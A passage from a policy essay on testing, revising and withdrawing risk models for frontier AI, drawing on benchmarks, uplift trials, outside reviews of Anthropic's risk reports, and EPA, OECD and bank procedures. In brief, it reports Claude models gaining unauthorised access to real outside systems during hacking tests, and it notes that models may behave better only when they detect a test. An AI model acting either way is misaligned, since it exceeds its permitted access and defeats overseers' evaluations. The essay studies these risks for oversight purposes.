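The choice affects other states too, since SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). In November 2026, Governor Newsom's office recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopts baseline standards for all companies, less will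 depend on where the compute threshold is set.

### Tests that AI systems have outgrown

Companies' benchmarks can also become less useful as AI systems improve. A system that fails a test of basic hacking skills is unlikely to manage a sophisticated attack, so a low score can help to rule out that danger, provided the testers got the system to perform at its best. Once AI systems solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer help to rule out the danger, although a high score doesn't prove that a system is dangerous.

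A common statistical model of test results shows why saturated benchmarks reveal so little. It gives each AI system a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and *a* sets how sharply success rises with capability:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose *a* is 0.2, and two AI systems have capabilities of 150 and 160. Their expected scores on two benchmarks of 40 tasks are:

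| | System at 150 | System at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with difficulty 130 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
| Benchmark with difficulty 155 | 10.8 | 29.2 |

The easier benchmark barely separates the models. On Anthropic's version of the index, ten points corresponded to about nine months of progress at the rate Anthropic's best AI models had sustained through Claude Opus 4.6. A saturated test can therefore fail to show a large change.

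Several tests of whether AI can do AI research are already at or near the limit of what they can measure. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation 15 months later, according to an article on the Chinese site 53AI. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

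In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of research ability. Those tests no longer helped to rule out the next level of risk. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that the process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for Opus 5. Even if all 16 employees answered honestly, such a small survey within the company that wants to release the model is weak evidence.

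Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all the Cybench hacking puzzles it attempted. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's cyber risk models, and the highest capability level those models cover is an AI system that solves every task. As real systems approach that level, the risk models will give them nearly the same estimate, however much they differ in skill. To tell them apart, someone would need to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts for new estimates.

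Anthropic now also uses the combined index to look for sudden jumps. The index can place AI systems on one scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, and it shows which benchmarks have become too easy (hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the earlier trend, which is within the margin of error.

The estimated trend can also change depending on which AI models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times (thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated a factor of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted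 most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). In November, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Behavioural tests can become less useful even if no model reaches the maximum score. Anthropic's recent system cards include an automated misalignment score, where lower is better. The score falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four AI models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan warned that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The larger models may behave better in general, or only when they detect a test.

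### Why companies revise their frameworks

Many developers publish a safety framework that specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A company might revise its framework because evidence has refuted a risk model or because it no longer wants to keep a commitment. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applies, and both can apply at once.

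OpenAI's framework originally tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for tracking, which required a risk of severe harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI had changed its view of which harms matter enough to track, but did not argue that its earlier assessment of GPT-4o was mistaken, so it relaxed a commitment rather than retiring a refuted risk model.

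Google DeepMind moved in the other direction five months later. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company cited its research on how AI manipulates people. Both companies could read the same published studies, so the evidence alone probably did not determine either decision.

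Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is harder to classify. The company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its AI models' capabilities. One reason it gave was that its tests often could not establish whether an AI model had crossed a threshold. Another was that if one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Inconclusive tests are a good reason to replace the tests, but they do not show that the danger is smaller, and on their own they could equally support more caution. The revision therefore mainly relaxed a commitment, although Anthropic also promised regular public risk reports.

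All three companies published their reasons. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, along with a justification. They do not have to identify which assumption failed or what evidence refuted it, so a developer could satisfy the rule by citing either competitors' failure to pause or an experiment that gave a different result.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models, also rates companies' risk management, including their risk modelling, safeguards and governance. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest overall at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. These totals don't rank the companies' risk models separately, and they predate the two most recent revisions. SaferAI also promotes the kind of quantitative risk modelling it scores companies on. Even so, a top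 score of 35% suggests that the companies' published practices fell well short of what SaferAI considers good.

### A forecast that its authors replaced

Kokotajlo and colleagues handled criticism of *AI 2027* more openly. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years, and drew on a mathematical model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of that model's structure.

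One of titotal's objections concerned the length of task that AI can complete. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling in task length takes 4.5 months, AI could complete tasks of any length after 45 months. The starting point has surprisingly little effect. An AI system that begins with one-hour tasks would reach 2,000-hour tasks in about 31 months, and one that begins with one-second tasks, which are 3,600 times shorter, would take about 41 months. The result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so better data on current AI systems would barely change it.

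Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, replied publicly, accepted some of the criticisms and made corrections. In December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which readers can run with their own assumptions. Its forecast for when AI would fully automate coding was about three years later than the old model's. The group said this was mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

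They could do this relatively easily because no company's capital requirement or legal duties depended on the old forecast. They also didn't need a regulator's permission to announce a less dramatic result.

Replacing the model did not settle whether its dates were too early. By November 2026, thezvi judged that the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. A forecast with a serious structural fault can still turn out closer to what happens than its replacement, so a single outcome is a poor test of which risk model is better.

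## How to test a risk model of something that has not happened

A bank gets a new outcome every trading day, so its supervisor can test the bank's risk model against a long series of outcomes. The Basel backtest does this for value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the days on which actual losses exceeded value-at-risk over 250 trading days, about a year.

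### What 250 trading days can show

A correct risk model should be exceeded on about 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 days. Bad luck can produce more. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceedances is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up these probabilities shows that a correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceedances and a 0.03% chance of ten or more. The Basel Committee used such figures to define three zones:

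| Days exceeded | Zone | Correct model (exceeded on 1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) | Faulty model (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

In the green zone, the supervisor leaves the bank's capital multiplier at three. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises in steps, from 3.4 at five exceedances to 3.85 at nine. In the red zone, it is four, and the supervisor presumes that the risk model is wrong.

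A bank in the red zone almost certainly has a faulty risk model, but the backtest can also miss a faulty model. If losses exceed the model's estimate twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of ending up in the green zone. Even so, everyone knows before the year begins which results will count against the bank, an advantage that few tests of AI risk models share.

### Why quiet years prove little

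Suppose a risk model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year. If that is right, the probability of *n* years without one is 0.9ⁿ. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis when it gives the observed result a probability below 5%. After 28 quiet years the probability is 5.2%, and after 29 it is 4.7%, so it would take 29 years to reject the estimate. Smaller risks take longer:

| Estimated chance per year | Event-free years needed to reject it |
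|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This calculation also assumes that the annual chance stays the same, which is unrealistic when companies replace their AI systems within months.

Years without a catastrophe do little to settle disagreements between forecasters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. These estimates differ 35-fold, but they imply similar probabilities that no catastrophe happens, 99.65% and 99.99%. If none happens, the result would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.003.

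Frontier AI assessors use event-free periods as evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it relied partly on the weeks in which the public had used the model without a major incident. This suggests that the model doesn't cause major incidents very often. But if it caused one every two months on average, a six-week period would still pass without one about half the time.

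Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts identified validation and updating as among the least developed technical parts of the field. The usual tools need data on many real outcomes, and waiting for catastrophes to happen would defeat the purpose of the risk model. The participants did not agree on what standard of validation would be good enough, but they suggested testing parts of a risk model separately and checking how its results respond to changes in the inputs.

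### Trials of single steps

An uplift trial can test one step of a scenario. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group access to an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a task. Developers and outside evaluators already run studies in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model.

Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing trial results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. Once an analyst has adjusted an estimate to fit a trial, that trial can no longer test the estimate.

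Suppose the hospital's analyst from the earlier example assumes that AI raises the share of novices who can break into the network from 10% to 30%. In an invented trial, six of the 50 novices given an AI system succeed, as do five of the 50 given only a search engine. If the 30% figure were right, the chance of six or fewer successes with AI would be only 0.25%, so the trial refutes that figure for people like these volunteers. The true success rate with AI could still plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%, so the trial doesn't show that AI is useless to them.

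A trial with ten people in each group would have been much less informative. One success among the ten people using AI would be a similar rate, but if the true rate were 30%, a group that small would still have one success or none 15% of the time. A small trial may therefore find no significant uplift even when the true uplift is large.

Trials can also test the structure of a risk model if the same people attempt several steps. The hospital's analyst estimated a 3% chance of completing a clinical attack by assuming that success at each of its three steps is independent of success at the others. If 100 volunteers with AI each attempt all three steps, the estimate implies that about three will complete them all, with only a 1% chance that eight or more will. A result of 15 would therefore refute the assumption of independence if the success rate for each step was as predicted. Testing each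 step on different people could not reveal this fault.

This kind of trial cannot show how many criminals will attempt the attack or which hospital they will choose. Volunteers stop when the session ends, while criminals can keep trying for weeks. A practice network may also have no staff defending it. Most of the scenario remains untested even if a prediction succeeds, though a failed prediction is strong evidence against the estimate for that step.

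Trials may become more important as AI spreads. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on attacks made without AI will become harder to find, so a trial's control group may become the only reliable baseline. Companies already act on trial results. In a reply that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited concerning results in biological uplift trials as one reason for the company's strict safeguards. He acknowledged that the safeguards also block legitimate work by biologists.

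### Near misses

In a precursor incident, the early steps of a scenario happen but the catastrophe does not. Such an incident can refute a claim that a step is impossible, or show that the step is more common than a risk model assumes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Any risk model that assumed such tests were certain to be isolated is therefore outdated.

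Turning the four cases into a rate is much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

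Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no comparable opportunity to break into anything. To estimate the chance of an intrusion when a test is accidentally online, an analyst needs to count only tests that were online. The four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to a single failure than to four independent ones.

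People also disagree about which assumption an incident refutes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals (aims an AI's developers did not intend), and later walked the letter back. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly sees little evidence that the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face were acting of their own volition, but it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. These cases can be used to test a risk model of accidental intrusions even if the motive is unknown, but the motive has to be settled before they can be used to test a risk model of AI systems that deliberately resist control.

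Jackson and colleagues add that precursors are poorly documented. Incident databases often leave out which AI tools an attacker used, and damage estimates vary widely between sources. Incidents may therefore appear to increase because reporting has improved, or appear absent because nobody has looked for them.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis doesn't need any outcomes. The analyst changes an input across its plausible range and sees how much the result moves. For the hospital, whose central estimate was $12.2 million a year, it might look like this:

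| Input | Plausible range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate, clinical attacks | 0.5%–15% | $4.7m–$48.2m |
| Completion rate, billing attacks | 4%–16% | $10.6m–$15.4m |
| Harm per billing attack | $1.5m–$3m | $11.4m–$13.8m |

Given the table, the hospital cannot claim to be safely below a cap of $15 million. The case for buying network monitoring instead of staff training is also weaker, because the range for clinical attacks extends below 1.1%, where training becomes the better buy. The analyst should investigate clinical attacks first, because learning the exact harm from a billing attack would hardly change the estimate.

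Changing one input at a time can make a result look more stable than it is. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the completion rate, expected harm quadruples, so the analyst also needs to change related inputs together. Even then, the analysis cannot reveal a scenario that is missing from the risk model.

### Do the same causes stay on top?

The workshop also discussed whether the ranking of a risk's main causes stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. One way to check is to calculate Shapley values. Modellers introduce the causes one at a time, record how much each adds to the total, and average the results over every possible order. The averaging is needed because the effect of doubling the number of attacks, for example, depends on whether the damage per attack has already risen.

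In the earlier invented example, AI strengthened existing criminal groups and raised expected damage from $10 million to $120 million a year. Attempts doubled, the success rate doubled and harm per success tripled. Suppose a second expert thinks that attempts will quadruple, the success rate will double and harm will rise by half. That also gives $120 million, but the causes of the $110 million increase are different:

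| Cause of the increase | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts per group | $31.7m | $57.5m |
| Higher success rate | $31.7m | $32.5m |
| More harm per success | $46.7m | $20.0m |

The first expert ranks harm per success as the largest cause, and the second ranks it as the smallest. Their totals don't show this disagreement, but it would lead the first to put more weight on limiting the damage and the second on blocking repeated attempts. A ranking that changes this much between experts refutes the claim that the risk model can identify the best safeguard. Agreement on the ranking would support that claim only modestly, since all the experts may be working with the same faulty structure.

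Jackson and colleagues suggest using several risk models with different structures. If their results diverge, comparing them shows which structural assumptions matter most. Weather forecasters also weight each model by its past accuracy. Nobody can calculate such weights for AI catastrophes, so an average of AI risk models would depend on someone's judgement of which models to trust.

### Scoring the forecasts that feed a risk model

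A risk model of a future catastrophe often contains forecasts about the next year or two, such as how capable AI will be or how widely people will use it. Those forecasts soon have outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what happened:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
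| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

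Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate, since most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Most of the errors were underestimates, and for a risk model their shared direction matters more than their size. Averaging would help if some forecasts were too high and others too low, but here many people made the same mistake. Todd, for example, had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The average of many forecasts made this way will still be too low.

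These results give reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress. They also weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' estimates because of their record in other subjects. They do not show that the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe are too low, since those also depend on how people respond to more capable AI. The table also contains few independent tests, because one unexpectedly fast year would make nearly every forecast in it wrong.

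A fair score also needs probabilities, not only best guesses. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027, which scores (1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86. One such miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, but if half the events a forecaster gives a 7% chance happen, those probabilities are too low.

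The forecast must also predict the quantity that the risk model uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of task AI can complete in real research. It reports that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts implied. This is compatible with Todd's findings, since forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating what those scores mean in practice.

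SaferAI's cyber risk models depend on both steps, because experts translate a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success. Correcting only the first error could make the final estimate worse if the two errors had been cancelling each other out. Touzet and colleagues therefore list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as a research priority.

### Review by outsiders

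An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which is easier if the argument is split into separate claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that the company's AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low.

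Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the AI models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk.

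Their last doubt is the most serious, because a method that would produce a low estimate even if the risk were high provides no evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic and METR agreed on the level of risk in August but had different grounds for expecting it to stay low. This difference matters because if the risk is low thanks to working safeguards, the conclusion may also hold for the next AI model, but if it is low because current models lack the necessary skills, the conclusion holds only until a more capable model arrives.

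In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers can also identify the weakest evidence for a conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, noted that the company based its finding of very low risk primarily on a survey of 16 of its employees.

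The reviewers depended on Anthropic for access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's partly redacted study of AI research at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, in which companies decide how much access to give, with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

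More access would not fully solve the problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Some scores on alignment benchmarks may be good only because training taught the AI model to do well on them. Without the agreed backtest zones that a bank examiner can use, an AI reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough, and two careful reviewers may decide differently.

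### Whether an untested number is worse than none

Critics of quantitative risk models for AI object that an untested number gives false confidence. An estimate of $12.2 million looks like a measurement, and readers may never learn that one of its inputs could be anywhere between 0.5% and 15%. Some participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justified complex risk models, since each added step needs another guess but makes the result look more precise.

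The usual reply is that companies and governments will make decisions anyway. A company that releases an AI model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure. If it writes down the figure and the assumptions behind it, critics can attack them, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* forecast.

Breakthrough Journal is scornful of "p(doom)", a person's single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. But it wants people to examine the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that seem precise, which is close to asking for an explicit risk model. Its objection is to probabilities given without their reasoning, so publishing the scenario and its inputs largely answers it.

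The reply is weaker when the assumptions are secret. Outsiders can't criticise an input that a company has redacted, so the published number gains authority without being challenged. The reply also doesn't justify every use of an untested estimate. A regulator that used the analyst's estimate to certify the hospital as below a $15 million cap would be relying on precision that nobody has tested. The regulator could instead ask for the range, the results of each partial test and the inputs that no test has covered, and refuse certification if the plausible range extends well above the cap.

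## How risk models are withdrawn, and a procedure for frontier AI

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and US bank supervisors each have a procedure that covers at least part of withdrawing and replacing a method. The EPA and OECD cases concern methods that supply only one component of a risk model, but the same steps could also work for frontier AI.

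### The EPA's list of air-quality models

A company that wants to build a power station in the US must show that its emissions won't push air pollution above legal limits. The company can't measure emissions from a plant it hasn't built, so it uses a dispersion model to calculate how the smoke will spread and how concentrated it will be at ground level. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to specify which models to use. The agency has done this since 1978 in its Guideline on Air Quality Models (now Appendix W of the regulations), which lists a preferred model for each kind of use.

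ISC3 was for many years the EPA's preferred model for most industrial sources of air pollution. In April 2000 the EPA proposed replacing it with AERMOD, which better represents the lowest layer of the atmosphere. According to the EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005), nearly every commenter objected to the requirement that applicants run a second model alongside AERMOD where a nearby building drags smoke towards the ground. The developers merged the two models, and the EPA published new test results for comment in September 2003. It adopted AERMOD in November 2005, and local authorities could still accept ISC3 for another year. The whole change took about six and a half years.

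The EPA tested AERMOD against 17 sets of field measurements from flat land, hilly land and sites near buildings. In 19 of 20 comparisons away from buildings, the version of AERMOD proposed in 2000 predicted the highest concentrations at least as well as ISC3 did. At a site called Lovett, ISC3's highest daily predictions were about nine times the measured level, while AERMOD's were about right. At Clifty Creek, ISC3 matched the measurements and AERMOD's predictions were about 25% too high, but the 2003 revision largely removed that error.

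The EPA did not require AERMOD to be the best model available. Commenters presented evidence that another model handled the air behind buildings better. The agency accepted this but judged AERMOD good enough for most buildings.

A model can outscore another by luck when there are few measurements. To address this, a protocol from the EPA (2020) first requires models to pass a screening test. A computer then draws many random samples from the available data and scores the remaining models on each one, a technique known as bootstrapping. If one model scores best in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky measurements.

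The EPA also ran both models on 96 invented sources to show companies how much their results would change. This "consequence analysis" exposed a coding error in AERMOD, but it could not show which model was right. In the 28 hilly cases, AERMOD never predicted a higher concentration than ISC3.

A regulator can withdraw a model without having a replacement, as the EPA did with CALPUFF. CALPUFF became the preferred model in 2003 for pollution that travels more than 50 kilometres. The EPA's *Revisions to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2017) removed that status because of well-documented scientific problems. Several commenters opposed removing it without a successor, and the EPA responded by letting applicants keep using CALPUFF, or similar models, for screening, which is a rough first check. For a full long-range assessment, applicants now need the EPA's approval for whichever model they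 choose. The change did not affect decisions that already relied on CALPUFF.

CALPUFF therefore lost its status for one use but kept it for others, including one with weak support. In 2005 the EPA had recommended CALPUFF for deciding which older plants must fit equipment to reduce haze. The EPA acknowledged in slides on the proposed change that it had made this recommendation without a full evaluation of how CALPUFF handles pollutants that form in the air, but it left the recommendation in place. When a regulator withdraws a model for one use, it should also check whether the same evidence undermines the model's other uses.

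Applicants can ask to use an alternative to a preferred model. An EPA office called the Model Clearinghouse reviews these requests. Its last five reviews before the 2017 rule took 28 days on average, ranging from less than a day to just over two months. Some companies wanted an external committee to approve alternatives. The EPA refused because the law gives that power to its Administrator and because another layer of review would cause delays.

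### The OECD's deletion of an animal test

The LD50 of a chemical is the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. Governments use it to classify and label chemicals, and from 1981 OECD Guideline 401 set out the standard test. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) describes the original test as scientifically sound. The guideline was still superseded, because the test made animals suffer and better methods existed.

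The OECD adopted three alternatives to Guideline 401 during the 1990s but did not delete the guideline straight away. It sent member countries a questionnaire about why their regulators needed acute oral toxicity data. In June 1999 the members concluded that the alternatives could not meet every need, and that Guideline 401 could not always do so either, according to the OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001). They therefore had the alternatives revised before Guideline 401 was deleted.

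The revised tests use about five to nine animals each, compared with at least 20 under Guideline 401. However, two of them give only a range for the LD50, and all three are likely to perform poorly for chemicals whose effects increase slowly with the dose. The OECD judged the revised tests by whether they could support the decisions that regulators had to make.

The deletion took effect on 17 December 2002, a year after the OECD adopted the revised tests. (The draft decision gives the date as 13 December in one place.) Regulators continued to accept tests begun before the deadline, even if companies submitted them years later. Companies had a strong reason to switch on time, because tests begun afterwards were not covered by the agreement under which OECD countries accept each other's data. A regulator could refuse those tests, and the company might have to start again.

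### Model risk in US banks

Banks use models to value assets, approve loans and estimate losses. In April 2011, US supervisors issued a letter, SR 11-7, on how to manage the risk of errors in these models. It gave each model an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

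The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes an inventory with enough information to understand the risks of a bank's models, both individually and together. It recommends considering the models together because one bad assumption can affect several of them. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

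If a model's performance deteriorates, a bank may redevelop it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it, provided it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. The guidance has no formal step for withdrawing a model, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

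SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. The American Banker article agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing down sensible uses, but criticises the agencies for removing a badly fitting framework without replacing it. The agencies tell banks to rely on their own governance for such tools, which leaves each bank to invent its own standard. This exclusion concerns the AI tools that banks use, not risk models of AI catastrophes, but any procedure for withdrawing those models also has to avoid leaving such a gap.

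### What the three procedures have in common

| | EPA air-quality models | OECD Guideline 401 | US bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The EPA, after public comment | The OECD Council, after experts from member countries agree | Each bank |
| Main evidence | Comparison with field measurements | Whether the alternatives meet regulators' needs | Validation and independent challenge |
| How users avoid a gap | One-year transition; old model kept for screening | Alternatives adopted first; one-year transition | Limited use before validation |
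| Earlier work | Remains valid | Tests begun before the deadline remain acceptable | Not covered |

The EPA and the OECD both named the method they were withdrawing, gave a date and told users what to do with unfinished work. Both also judged methods according to their use. The bank guidance adds continuous monitoring and a list of the models in use. Without that list, a supervisor may not know which decisions depend on a faulty model.

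The OECD could keep accepting old LD50 results because they were still correct. This approach is less suitable for AI, because decisions that relied on a risk model may be unsafe if evidence has refuted one of its assumptions. Earlier decisions can stand until their next scheduled review if the model was superseded only because a better one exists, but someone needs to check them if an assumption has failed.

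### A procedure for frontier AI

No AI regulator has a complete procedure of this kind. Some parts of the one below come from a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026, and the rest are inferences from the three procedures above.

| Part | From the 2026 workshop | From other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Discussed who should maintain risk models, without agreement | SR 11-7 |
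| Assumptions register | Proposed | Bank model inventories |
| Triggers for review | Proposed | Bank monitoring |
| A status for each use | – | CALPUFF |
| Test for a replacement | – | EPA performance tests; the OECD's check of regulators' needs |
| Interim rule | – | EPA screening; bank limits on unvalidated models |
| Re-examination of past decisions | – | EPA rules on newly discovered violations |

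The owner is a named person who keeps the risk model up to date and must respond when someone challenges it. The owner does not decide whether to withdraw it because, as the bank histories showed, owners are least likely to report problems with their risk model when it makes the risk look low.

The assumptions register should record the evidence for each assumption, which decisions depend on it, and how wrong it would have to be to change those decisions. Risk models that share an assumption should refer to the same entry, so that a single piece of evidence about it prompts a review of every model that uses it.

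Triggers are events that start a review, such as a new attack campaign or a new capability test result. To notice these events, the people maintaining the register need incident databases, reports on attackers and logs of how attackers use AI systems. Companies hold much of this information, so the procedure would have to give the maintainers access to it.

Each use of a risk model then has one of four statuses:

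| Status | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Current | The risk model may support this use |
| Under review | Existing decisions stand, but new ones follow the interim rule |
| Conditional | The risk model may support this use with a stated correction or limit |
| Withdrawn | The risk model may not support this use |

A replacement should have to predict new evidence at least as well as the old risk model when both are tested on trials or incidents that neither model's developers have seen. It should also have to provide the information required for the decision, since a risk model that only ranks safeguards cannot show whether a risk is below a limit. Requiring a replacement to be right about everything would keep a refuted risk model in use indefinitely.

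The interim rule applies from the start of a review until a replacement model is ready. The simplest version replaces the doubtful assumption with a cautious one, such as assuming that attackers always succeed at that step. If the estimated risk is still acceptable, the decision can go ahead. Otherwise, the decision is delayed or the developer adds safeguards. This avoids a gap in the rules and removes the owner's incentive to delay the replacement.

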